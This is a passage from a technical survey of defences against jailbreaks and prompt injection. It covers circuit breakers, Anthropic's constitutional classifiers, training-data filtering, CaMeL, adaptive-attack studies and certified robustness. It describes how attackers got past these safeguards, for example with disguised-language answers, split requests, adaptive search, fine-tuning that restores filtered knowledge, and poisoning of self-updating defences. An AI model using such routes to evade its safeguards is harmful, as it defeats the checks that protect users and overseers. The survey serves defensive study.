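The method's protection depends on which harms the training text covers. Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of that text and found that protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category. Training on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less than training on a broad one such as illegal activities. A developer who overlooks a category of harm may therefore leave it poorly protected, and an attacker could exploit that without a new technique. The approach also covers only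 content that a model should never produce, and the main experiments used single-turn conversations.

The robustness figures are open to doubt. One attack, which directly changes a model's embeddings, had succeeded 9.6% and 15.7% of the time on the two models. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised both rates to 100% in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

A safeguard can work on a model's internal states and still not be attack-agnostic. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained a detector on the activations that known jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce, and used it to skip the layers where the two differed most. On a Llama model without built-in refusals, this blocked 78% of jailbreaks and left the answers to 94% of harmless prompts intact. The method needs labelled jailbreaks, so it may fail on jailbreaks unlike them.

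### Classifiers trained from written rules

A developer who runs a model on its own servers can also use a second model to monitor it for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The system starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the permitted categories include explaining high-school chemistry, and the forbidden ones include purifying restricted chemicals.

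A language model uses the rules to write thousands of example requests and answers, both harmful and harmless. The developer trains two classifiers on these examples. One checks the user's input. The other checks the answer as it is being written, estimates after each token the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if that probability gets too high. To cover a new kind of harm, the developer changes the rules and generates new examples.

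The system relies on harmful content being recognisable in the text, however the attacker obtained it. But its designers also trained it on attacks. They rewrote the training examples using translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and asked a language model to invent further attacks from descriptions of known ones. So only the system's rules are attack-agnostic. Training on attacks is sensible for a developer, but it makes the system poor evidence of what a safeguard can do without such training.

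#### Two versions, two tests

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

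The test focuses on universal jailbreaks because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs correct answers to many questions in a row. This makes it easier to pass than a test requiring that no attack ever works. Participants did extract some harmful information. One also appeared to have succeeded completely, but this was due to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

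The prototype refused too many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block requests about chemical weapons and tested it with automated evaluations. It refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts not used in training, compared with 14% for the model alone. The refusal rate on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute.

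The two sets of results come from different versions: the 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype, and the low refusal rate is from the later version. A 95% block rate on a fixed set of attempts is also weak evidence of how well the safeguard would block attackers who can keep trying.

#### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got around Anthropic's earlier system. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or get an answer in disguised language that made sense only to someone who had seen the prompt. A classifier that reads only the answer is unlikely to catch the second kind.

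Such tricks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49.0% under another. But the difference between those two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. This took about 50% more compute, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% to the larger one, which alone can block an answer. The smaller classifier takes about a third as much compute as the larger one, so the two together take about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger one on everything. More efficient models and software lowered this figure further.

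In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got more than five of eight dangerous questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Compute (exchange classifier = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.67 |
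| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.19 |

The exchange classifier looks twice as robust as the older design, but the numbers are small. If both systems had the same underlying rate, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities by chance about a quarter of the time. The third system's matching rate makes the improvement more believable. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is more robust. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

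#### The production system

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no compute because it takes a weighted sum of activations the guarded model has already produced. Training averages the probe's score over several neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token doesn't mark a whole answer as harmful. When the probe raises an alarm, a second stage combines its score with that of a separate classifier.

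The system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier, and about one twenty-seventh of the compute of the separate input and output classifiers in the table. Anthropic ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or 500 per million. The 2025 system caused 3,800 additional refusals per million. The 500 include any flagged exchanges that were harmful, so the false-alarm rate is lower still.

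Over 1,700 hours of human testing produced no universal jailbreak, and testers found vulnerabilities at a lower rate than in any of the other systems. This is probably the best published result for a safeguard of this kind. However, testers in the paid programme also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier two-stage system in the last row of the table, and experts working outside the programme then found several, with much effort and automated tools. The results for both generations also come from the company that built the classifiers.

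The approach has some limits that better classifiers will not remove. A system that evaluates each conversation separately cannot detect a request that someone splits across several accounts. Classifiers also protect only models that stay on the developer's servers, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier.

### Filtering the training data

For models with public weights, the safeguard has to be in the weights, which attackers can change. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) therefore tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They reasoned that fine-tuning can quickly restore knowledge that a model has learned to hide, but has to teach from scratch whatever the model never learned.

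The researchers, from the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered out material related to biological weapons in up to two stages:

1. A search for listed terms flags any document that contains at least two of them. This left more than 90% of documents untouched.
2. A small classifier, trained on documents that experts had labelled, decides which flagged documents to remove.

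The strictest version skips the classifier and removes everything flagged, about 8% of the main training text. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training, and the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of other knowledge.

#### How much tampering the models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that Tamirisa and colleagues had used to test their tamper-resistant models. They found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also used a format that doesn't show the choices together. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance.

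The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the filtered subject for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this far better than models with circuit breakers, with or without LAT. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier methods. Tamirisa and colleagues' TAR often failed within 1,000 steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless data, which had undone several earlier safeguards, did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. Circuit breakers quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning.

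The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors and used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training. Someone who can run 10,000 steps can presumably run 50,000. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good text would be harder to get, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce. But a determined group might have its own documents, and nobody knows how much text an attacker would need.

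#### What filtering does not prevent

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the summary. An assistant that can search the web may therefore find facts it lacks, although a user who can find the right paper may not need the assistant.

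Circuit breakers helped here because they disrupted the model's use of the text in its prompt. Filtering and circuit breakers together also withstood several attacks better than either alone. But none of the defences worked when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the summary.

Filtering training data also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues offer the plausible but untested explanation that a model learns facts about a pathogen from a small number of documents but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere.

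Adding false information about biological weapons to the training text brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

The models in these experiments were small and weak by current standards, and had no training as chat assistants. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn.

### Keeping untrusted data from steering actions

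The safeguards described so far mostly concern what a model knows or writes. An agent, a language model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, can also do damage without writing anything objectionable. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested defences on agents built from two small open models, using nine jailbreak attacks. How well a defence worked depended heavily on the model and the attack. They also found that a filter could make the final answer safe while the agent's planning, memory or use of tools remained unsafe. A low rate of harmful answers is therefore not enough to show that an agent is secure.

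Prompt injection is a particular problem because the harmful instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as forwarding a document, which no rule about harmful content would catch. The action is wrong because the instruction came from a stranger's email and not from the user.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, dealt with this by changing the system around the model. They assume that an attacker can fool any language model that reads untrusted text, and limit what a fooled model can do. Their system, CaMeL, separates the user's instructions from the data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of the next team meeting in an email and send it to a colleague:

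1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program, with steps such as "search the email", "extract the date" and "send it to this colleague".
2. A second language model reads the email and extracts the date. It has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
4. Before each action, the software checks these records against security policies. A policy might forbid sending a private document to an address that came from an untrusted email.

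An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the date, but it cannot add a step to the program or change which tools the program calls. This holds however the attacker words the instruction, because the model that writes the program never sees it. Unlike a high block rate, this guarantee doesn't rely on a model recognising the attack, provided the software has no faults and the policies cover the actions that matter.

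In AgentDojo, a test suite for assistants that use tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Some of the difficulty is built into the design. If a user asks an assistant to carry out whatever an email requests, nobody can write the program before reading the email.

CaMeL's guarantee does not cover every harm an attacker can cause. An attacker can still plant false information on a web page, which the system may then repeat in a summary. Private data can also leak indirectly, for example if it affects how many times a program repeats a step. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who are asked to approve too many actions may start approving them without reading. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it gives no protection against a user who wants something harmful.

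## Attackers who adapt to the defence, and defences updated in reply

A safeguard can do well in tests and still fail against an attacker who has studied how it works. Researchers have shown this repeatedly, first for image classifiers and more recently for language models. Some no longer expect any defence to last, and plan to repair their defences after each new attack. These repairs limit some kinds of harm but come too late to prevent others.

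### The order of play

An adaptive attacker designs an attack knowing which defence the defender has already committed to. In their position paper, Dai and colleagues describe robustness as a game with this order. The defender chooses a training method, and the attacker then chooses an attack procedure, which may depend on that method. The defender trains and deploys the model, and the attacker alters its inputs. The defender wins if the error rates on altered and unaltered inputs both stay below agreed limits.

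A static test uses attacks that existed before the defence, whereas an adaptive attacker chooses an attack after the defence is fixed. Suppose a designer can choose between two linear classifiers, with weights (1, 4) and (4, 1). Both give an input a margin of 1.2, and an attacker can lower either of the two input numbers by 0.35. If the designer knows that the attack will lower the second number, (4, 1) is the better choice, because the attack reduces the margin by only 0.35, to 0.85. But if the designer commits to (4, 1) first, the attacker lowers the first number instead, which reduces the margin by 1.4, and the attack succeeds. The weights (1, 4) fail in the same way when the attacker lowers the second number.

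In general, if D(d, a) is the damage that attack a does to defence d, then

max over a of [ min over d of D(d, a) ] ≤ min over d of [ max over a of D(d, a) ]

The designer replies to a known attack on the left side, and the attacker replies to a known defence on the right. In the example, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 1.4. The two sides are equal if, for instance, one defence is best against every attack, but designers rarely have such a defence.

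### Counting success per input

Test reports often list a success rate for each attack, which can badly understate how often an attacker can succeed. Suppose a test has ten inputs. One attack fools the model on inputs 1 to 4, and another fools it on inputs 5 to 8. Each attack succeeds on 40% of the inputs, so the average risk, as defined earlier, is 40%. But an attacker who uses whichever attack works on each input succeeds on 80%, which is the union risk.

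Results reported separately for each attack can greatly understate the error rate that an attacker with all of them could cause. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested one CIFAR-10 network against twelve attacks. It classified 26.6% of pictures correctly under the most damaging single attack, but only 8.4% correctly under every one of the twelve.

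Counting this way assumes that the attacker can find out which attack works. Someone with the model's weights can try each attack on a private copy, and someone using a chatbot can read the answer and try again. An attacker who gets one attempt and no feedback can't choose as well, so the 80% in the example would be too high for them.

### Nine image defences in 2018

Nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model but offered no certificates. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked all nine under each paper's own threat model. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design. The attacks defeated six of these seven completely and one partially.

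There were three ways in which the defences spoiled the gradient, and each had a remedy:

- Some included a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter meant to clean the picture. The attacker can run this step as normal but calculate the gradient as if it were a similar, smoother step.
- Some made random changes to the picture or the network. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws.
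- Some used such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control. The attacker can restate the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the chain.

The six defences kept at most 9% accuracy when tested without the adversarial training that some of their designers had added. The seventh kept 55% on handwritten digits. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with projected gradient descent (PGD) kept 47% on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not disprove the original claims about it. The only other defence without obfuscated gradients was also a form of adversarial training, and it kept 15% even though the ℓ∞ limit on the attack was half as large.

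Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a search is failing. A search with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and an attacker with the weights should do better than one who can only send queries. An attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed. If any of these does not hold in a test, the network's apparent robustness probably reflects a poor search.

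### Thirteen more in 2020

Almost no papers on defences tested against adaptive attacks in 2017. About a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020, but the results were still unreliable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from major conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended or ordinary baseline model. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

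A common mistake was to reuse an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence, which is close to a static test of the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers and needed no new techniques, but someone had to read the paper and the code, guess which component mattered and attack it. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks.

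The thirteen defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defences fail. It does show that the phrase "tested against adaptive attacks" is weak evidence of robustness on its own. Passing such a test means that particular people failed to break the defence, so readers need to know how hard those people tried. Designers testing their own defence also have little reason to persist after the first few attacks fail.

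### Twelve language-model defences in 2025

Researchers who moved on to language models largely went back to static tests, or ran general-purpose attacks with little computing power. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of attacks succeeded, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

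The table shows part of the results, for attacks on a tool-using assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static test used a ready-made injection, while the adaptive search could make up to 800 queries and learn from the replies.

| Defence | Type | Ordinary tasks completed | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text in the prompt | 75% | 28% | 99% |
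| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the model | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON had perfect scores in the static test. PIGuard also gave the most protection against the search, but it prevented the assistant from completing nearly half the tasks it could otherwise complete. The static test is even less informative for GPT-5 Mini. With no defence, static attacks on this model succeeded 0% of the time, but the search succeeded 75% of the time.

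Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, compared with a reported 2% in a static test. They also defeated circuit breakers, which disrupt the internal states behind harmful answers, on every request in the HarmBench test.

Some combinations held up better. The search's success rate against GPT-5 Mini ranged from 47% to 81%, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to raise these rates, but they did not test this.

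The human competition mentioned earlier had more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Across 29 combinations of model, defence and task, the participants had a 100% success rate, against 69% for the automated search. This comparison favours the participants, because a success by any of them counted, while the search had only one run. Three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The 100% is therefore the combined result of many attackers, whom a widely used product also faces.

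### Why attack-agnostic does not mean adaptive-proof

Designers of an attack-agnostic defence use no knowledge of particular attacks, but this doesn't limit what an attacker can later learn about the defence, including the assumption it relies on.

One of the thirteen defences from 2020 is a simple example. It kept only the largest outputs in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to a picture caused abrupt jumps. This used no examples of attacks. It relied on attackers needing a smooth gradient, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented it all the same. Circuit breakers, whose training text contained no jailbreak prompts, are a more recent example. (Nasr and colleagues class them with defences trained on attacks, a description that fits the other two defences in that group better.)

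Whether a defence uses attack examples does not determine whether it resists adaptive attackers. Adversarial training with PGD depends on a particular attack procedure, yet in 2018 it held up against attackers who knew all about it, as long as they stayed within the attack set used in training.

A defence has a better chance against an adaptive attacker if it limits what the attacker can influence. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar systems, which plan an assistant's actions before reading any untrusted text. Attacks on these systems would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the paper's scenarios, because nothing the attacker wrote could change the plan. The researchers add that such systems suit only some tasks.

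### Whether real attackers are weaker

Few real attackers have the model's weights, a description of the defence and a large computing budget, so a defence that fails against experts from several leading AI companies might still stop nearly everyone else.

Not knowing the defence seems to hinder attackers only modestly. The competition's organisers didn't tell participants which defences they faced, or whether there were any. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 as the underlying model, the automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% with it. Security engineers traditionally assume that attackers know a system's design, and these results suggest that developers gain little by assuming otherwise.

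A lack of money does little to stop attackers either. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. A patient person with an ordinary account could send a hundred queries in an afternoon. Some other attacks required more resources because they involved training a separate model to write the prompts.

The objection is stronger about persistence. In the competition, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one Gemini model from 11.1% to 0.4%. A person who gives up after ten tries would probably fail. But if attempts were independent, 500 of them would have an 87% chance of at least one success, and real attackers learn from their failures. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic's early classifier prototype also withstood thousands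 of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, so some defences hold out against motivated people for a while.

A developer can reasonably plan for weaker attackers when each successful attack does little harm, but the most capable attacker matters more than the typical one when a model could help someone build a weapon.

### Adversarial resilience

If determined attackers eventually get through, it matters how quickly the defender recovers. Dai and colleagues argue in their position paper that a defence should come with a way to update it, and they call the resulting property adversarial resilience. A defence has it if it meets four conditions:

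- Its error rate under attacks that have appeared before stays below a limit δₖ.
- When a new attack appears, the error rate stays below a looser limit δᵤ.
- Within a time Δt, an update brings the error rate back below δₖ, with the new attack included.
- Its error rate on unaltered inputs always stays below a limit δ_c.

Because the definition includes Δt, one successful attack no longer means the defender has lost. The definition sets no values for the limits, because what is tolerable depends on the use. A social media filter can let some harmful posts through for a day, but it is a serious failure if a face-recognition lock admits the wrong person for a day.

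Updating has its own difficulties. The defender may see only the altered input, without the original or the correct label. A few examples may not be enough, since adversarial training usually needs many. Training on a new attack can make a model less resistant to old ones. An attacker who knows that the system learns from its inputs can also poison it by submitting examples chosen to make the update harmful.

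### Continual robust training

A simpler version of the problem assumes that the defender learns the definition of each new attack, for example from a published paper. The defender can then generate labelled examples from the original training data, which also prevents this kind of poisoning. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues developed a method for this case that starts with adversarial training on the known attacks and fine-tunes the network whenever a new one appears.

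Fine-tuning on the new attack alone causes severe forgetting. A CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ2 changes had 69.7% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. After fine-tuning on spatial attacks, this fell to 45.5%. The researchers therefore add a penalty during both stages:

λ · max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the list of scores the network gives each class for the original picture x, and C(x) contains the altered versions allowed by the attack in use. The penalty is similar to variation regularisation, but it compares an altered picture with the original instead of with another altered picture. With this penalty, accuracy under ℓ2 attacks fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

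The penalty is based on a bound on how much the losses under two attacks can differ. Apart from a term that shrinks as the sample grows, the difference is at most a constant times the sum of the largest average score changes that the two attacks can cause. The bound applies even if neither attack set contains the other, but it is loose. On the linear classifier with weights 1 and 4, the ℓ∞ attack moves the score by 1.0 and the ℓ1 attack by 1.4, so the bound on the difference in losses is 2.4. The actual losses, calculated as log(1 + e^(−margin)), are about 0.6 and 0.8, a difference of about 0.2.

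The table shows one network over three updates. Each update alternated between training on all the known attacks, using those with higher recent losses more often. The last column shows the accuracy when the attacker can pick any of the four attacks for each picture.

| Stage | ℓ2 | Spatial | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | Any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on ℓ2 | 69.8% | 48.2% | 34.0% | 65.5% | 31.3% |
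| After adding spatial attacks | 59.2% | 65.1% | 15.4% | 63.3% | 15.3% |
| After adding ℓ∞ | 68.0% | 61.6% | 36.6% | 72.2% | 35.5% |
| After adding recolouring | 68.1% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 72.4% | 34.9% |

The penalty helped most before any updates. Without it, the initial network had 2.1% accuracy under spatial attacks and 1.2% when the attacker could use any of the four attack types. With it, the initial network was within four points of the final result.

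The first update improved accuracy under spatial attacks but more than halved it under ℓ∞ attacks, which the defender didn't yet know about.

Suppose a user of this network tolerates error rates of up to 50% under known attacks and 70% under new ones, and allows four hours for recovery. The network meets these limits when spatial attacks appear, because the error rate is at most 68.7% and an update of about three and a half hours brings it down to 44%. When ℓ∞ attacks appear, the error rate jumps to about 85% and the next update brings it down only to 64%, so the network fails both error limits.

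The whole sequence took 26.9 hours of computation. Training from scratch on the most damaging of the four attacks took 61.1 hours and gave somewhat better accuracy, 37.4% under any of the four. Fine-tuning on the worst known attack for each picture, without the penalty, reached 36.0% in about the same total time as the regularised method. But its last update took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for the regularised method, which therefore mainly offers faster recovery and better protection before an attack is known. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues acknowledge that the regularised method doesn't beat existing methods everywhere. Training from scratch did better on CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet.

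### Learning from a few jailbreaks

Developers of language models rarely get a mathematical definition of a new attack. They get a handful of conversations in which it worked. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether this is enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Their strongest method updates a classifier that checks prompts before the model sees them:

1. The developer observes one successful example of a jailbreak strategy.
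2. A language model writes up to 1,000 variations on it, covering other harmful requests.
3. The developer fine-tunes the classifier on these variations together with harmless prompts.

Updating the classifier with one example of each of six attack strategies cut the success rate of new attacks using those strategies more than 240-fold, averaged over three language models. It cut the success rate of variants the developer had not seen more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. Much of the reduction came from the generated variations. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time without them and 1.3% with them.

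A simpler method used text-matching rules generated from the same examples. Like a signature-based intrusion detector, it worked well against repeats of an observed strategy, but its effectiveness dropped much more against the variants.

The variants were meant to imitate attackers who adjust to a repair, but the researchers chose them in advance, and nobody attacked the updated classifier after studying it. Peng and colleagues say that attackers who know the method might find ways to exploit it, and they leave that question to further research.

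### Defences that keep updating

Later systems repeat the cycle continuously. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and builds a library of written security policies. After each task, a language model classifies the result as harmful or harmless. If it was harmful, the system writes a policy describing what to check for. The system adds relevant policies to the instructions for later tasks.

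They compared this with fixed defences on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two of the tests used automated attackers that revise their prompts after seeing the defended model's replies. These are the attack success rates:

| Defence | Ready-made attacks | AutoDAN-Turbo (adaptive) | X-Teaming (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, a fixed classifier | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
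| SafeHarbor, which retrieves safety rules | 9.6% | 93.4% | 35.2% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

Llama Guard 3 stopped about two-thirds of the ready-made attacks that would otherwise have worked, but almost none from AutoDAN-Turbo. The updating defence did far better. Its advantage was smaller on another model, Kimi K3, where AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 10.4% of the time against the updating defence and 12.2% against SafeHarbor. The designers ran these tests themselves, using general-purpose attackers. The system still needs a test by outsiders who know how the policy library works, because outsiders broke the thirteen defences of 2020.

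*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system at the security company Sangfor that generates about 4,000 training examples for each new threat and retrains a small classifier. Adapting to a threat takes 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. In two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. Sangfor staff contributed to the study, and these figures measure how quickly a repair passes the company's tests, not how long it withstands later attacks.

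*CAITLYN* (2026) tests a system that writes rules to detect injection attacks, and also lets the attacker adapt to those rules. An attacker who could read the rules rewrote attacks they had blocked, and 38 of 113 got through. Another update caught all 38 but raised false alarms from 0.4% to 2.0% of harmless inputs. The result looks reassuring partly because the test ended after the defender's update, before the attacker could adapt again. If every round raised false alarms this much, users would soon find the system a nuisance.

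Updating a defence also gives attackers a new target. *CAITLYN* installations can share what they learn, so an attacker posing as an ordinary participant could submit fabricated examples that cause false alarms or create gaps in every installation. Le and colleagues cite similar work in which poisoned memories compromised self-updating agents across sessions.

### What an update cannot undo

A repair prevents only future successes, so the damage depends on how long the attack worked beforehand. If an attack succeeds 20 times a day, goes unnoticed for ten days and takes seven more to repair, it succeeds 340 times. Cutting the repair time to one day reduces the total to 220, while cutting the detection time to one day reduces it to 160. Faster detection helps more than faster retraining here, but the attackers who matter most have every reason to keep their methods secret. Peng and colleagues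 note that monitoring works best if most people who find jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users.

Rapid response comes too late if a single answer can cause a disaster, or if an agent can delete data or send out private files in one action. It works better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer may notice and close the gap partway through. It also works better if people tend to try a jailbreak on minor requests before using it for something dangerous. Even then, the attacker keeps whatever the model has already revealed.

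A developer cannot fix model weights it has already released. It can publish a safer version, and companies that host the model may adopt it, but anyone who downloaded the old version can keep using it. An attack that works on the old weights will keep working, and the attacker can use it without sending the developer any queries that might reveal it.

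## Lower bounds that hold for every attack in a set

Updating a defence helps only after someone has noticed an attack, whereas a certificate works in advance. It proves that no change in a stated attack set can make a model fail, including changes nobody has thought of. For large networks, the available proofs cover only small changes to an input, which for language models means a few words. Other proofs show that no defence of a certain kind can succeed completely.

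### Two bounds on robust accuracy

Nobody can compute the robust accuracy of a large network directly, but researchers can bound it from both sides:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly, with a proof that no change in the set can cause an error. Suppose a certificate covers 40 of 100 pictures, and the model still classifies 65 correctly under the strongest attacks anyone has tried. True robust accuracy then lies between 40% and 65%. The 25 pictures that make up the difference are undecided, because the known attacks fail on them but no proof shows that every attack in the set will.

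A better attack could lower the measured 65% to, say, 50%, as better attacks lowered the figures for diffusion purification, but the true figure cannot be below 40%. The proof makes no assumption about how attackers search, so reading it doesn't help an adaptive attacker. Conservative weighting, by contrast, limits the loss only under attacks on the designer's list.

The guarantee covers only attacks in the stated set. For the linear classifier with weights 1 and 4 and a margin of 1.2, an ℓ∞ change of size ε lowers the margin by at most 5ε, so no ℓ∞ change below 0.24 can alter the answer. By the same reasoning, no ℓ1 change below 0.3 can alter it. Both certificates are exact, but neither protects against the ℓ1 attack of size 0.35 from the earlier example.

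Deep networks have no such simple formula. Chen, Wei and colleagues note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) that exact verification is still hard to scale to modern networks. Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by turning the network into a different classifier that is easier to certify.

### Randomised smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the standard version for pictures in 2019. It has four steps:

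1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run an ordinary classifier on each copy and take the most common answer.
3. Use the count to calculate a cautious estimate, p, of the probability that the classifier gives this answer on a noisy copy.
4. If p is above one half, certify the radius

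R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A share p of the distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.976) is about 1.98. No change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the most probable answer.

The proof uses the worst classifier that could have produced the measured p. Noisy copies of the original picture form a cloud around it, and noisy copies of the attacked picture form an identical, overlapping cloud a distance d away. The worst classifier gives its wrong answers where the attacked cloud is densest relative to the original one, because wrong answers there cause the most errors on attacked copies without changing p. With normal noise, that relative density depends only on how far a copy lies in the direction of the attack, so the worst classifier is right on one side of a flat boundary and wrong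 on the other.

To be right on a share p of the original cloud, it must have its boundary at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. An attack of length d moves the cloud that much closer to the boundary, and the share of right answers falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

This reaches one half when d equals R. For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.976, the network still classifies at least 84% of the noisy copies correctly after an attack of length 0.5. Any network with the same p does at least as well as the worst one.

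The bound is exact for a linear classifier because its boundary is flat. The example input lies 1.2/√17 ≈ 0.29 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labels about 72% of the input's noisy copies correctly, so the certified distance is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.72) ≈ 0.29, which matches the true distance. A deep network's boundary curves, so the nearest error may be farther away than the certified distance.

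### What a conservative estimate costs

Step 3 matters because nobody knows the exact probability. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer. Using p = 0.99 gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, but the true probability might be lower. A 99.9% lower confidence limit exceeds the true probability in at most one sample in 1,000. Here it is about 0.976, which reduces the radius to about 0.99.

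| Copies that agree | Radius from the raw share | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 990 of 1,000 | 1.16 | 0.976 | 0.99 |
| 9,900 of 10,000 | 1.16 | 0.987 | 1.11 |
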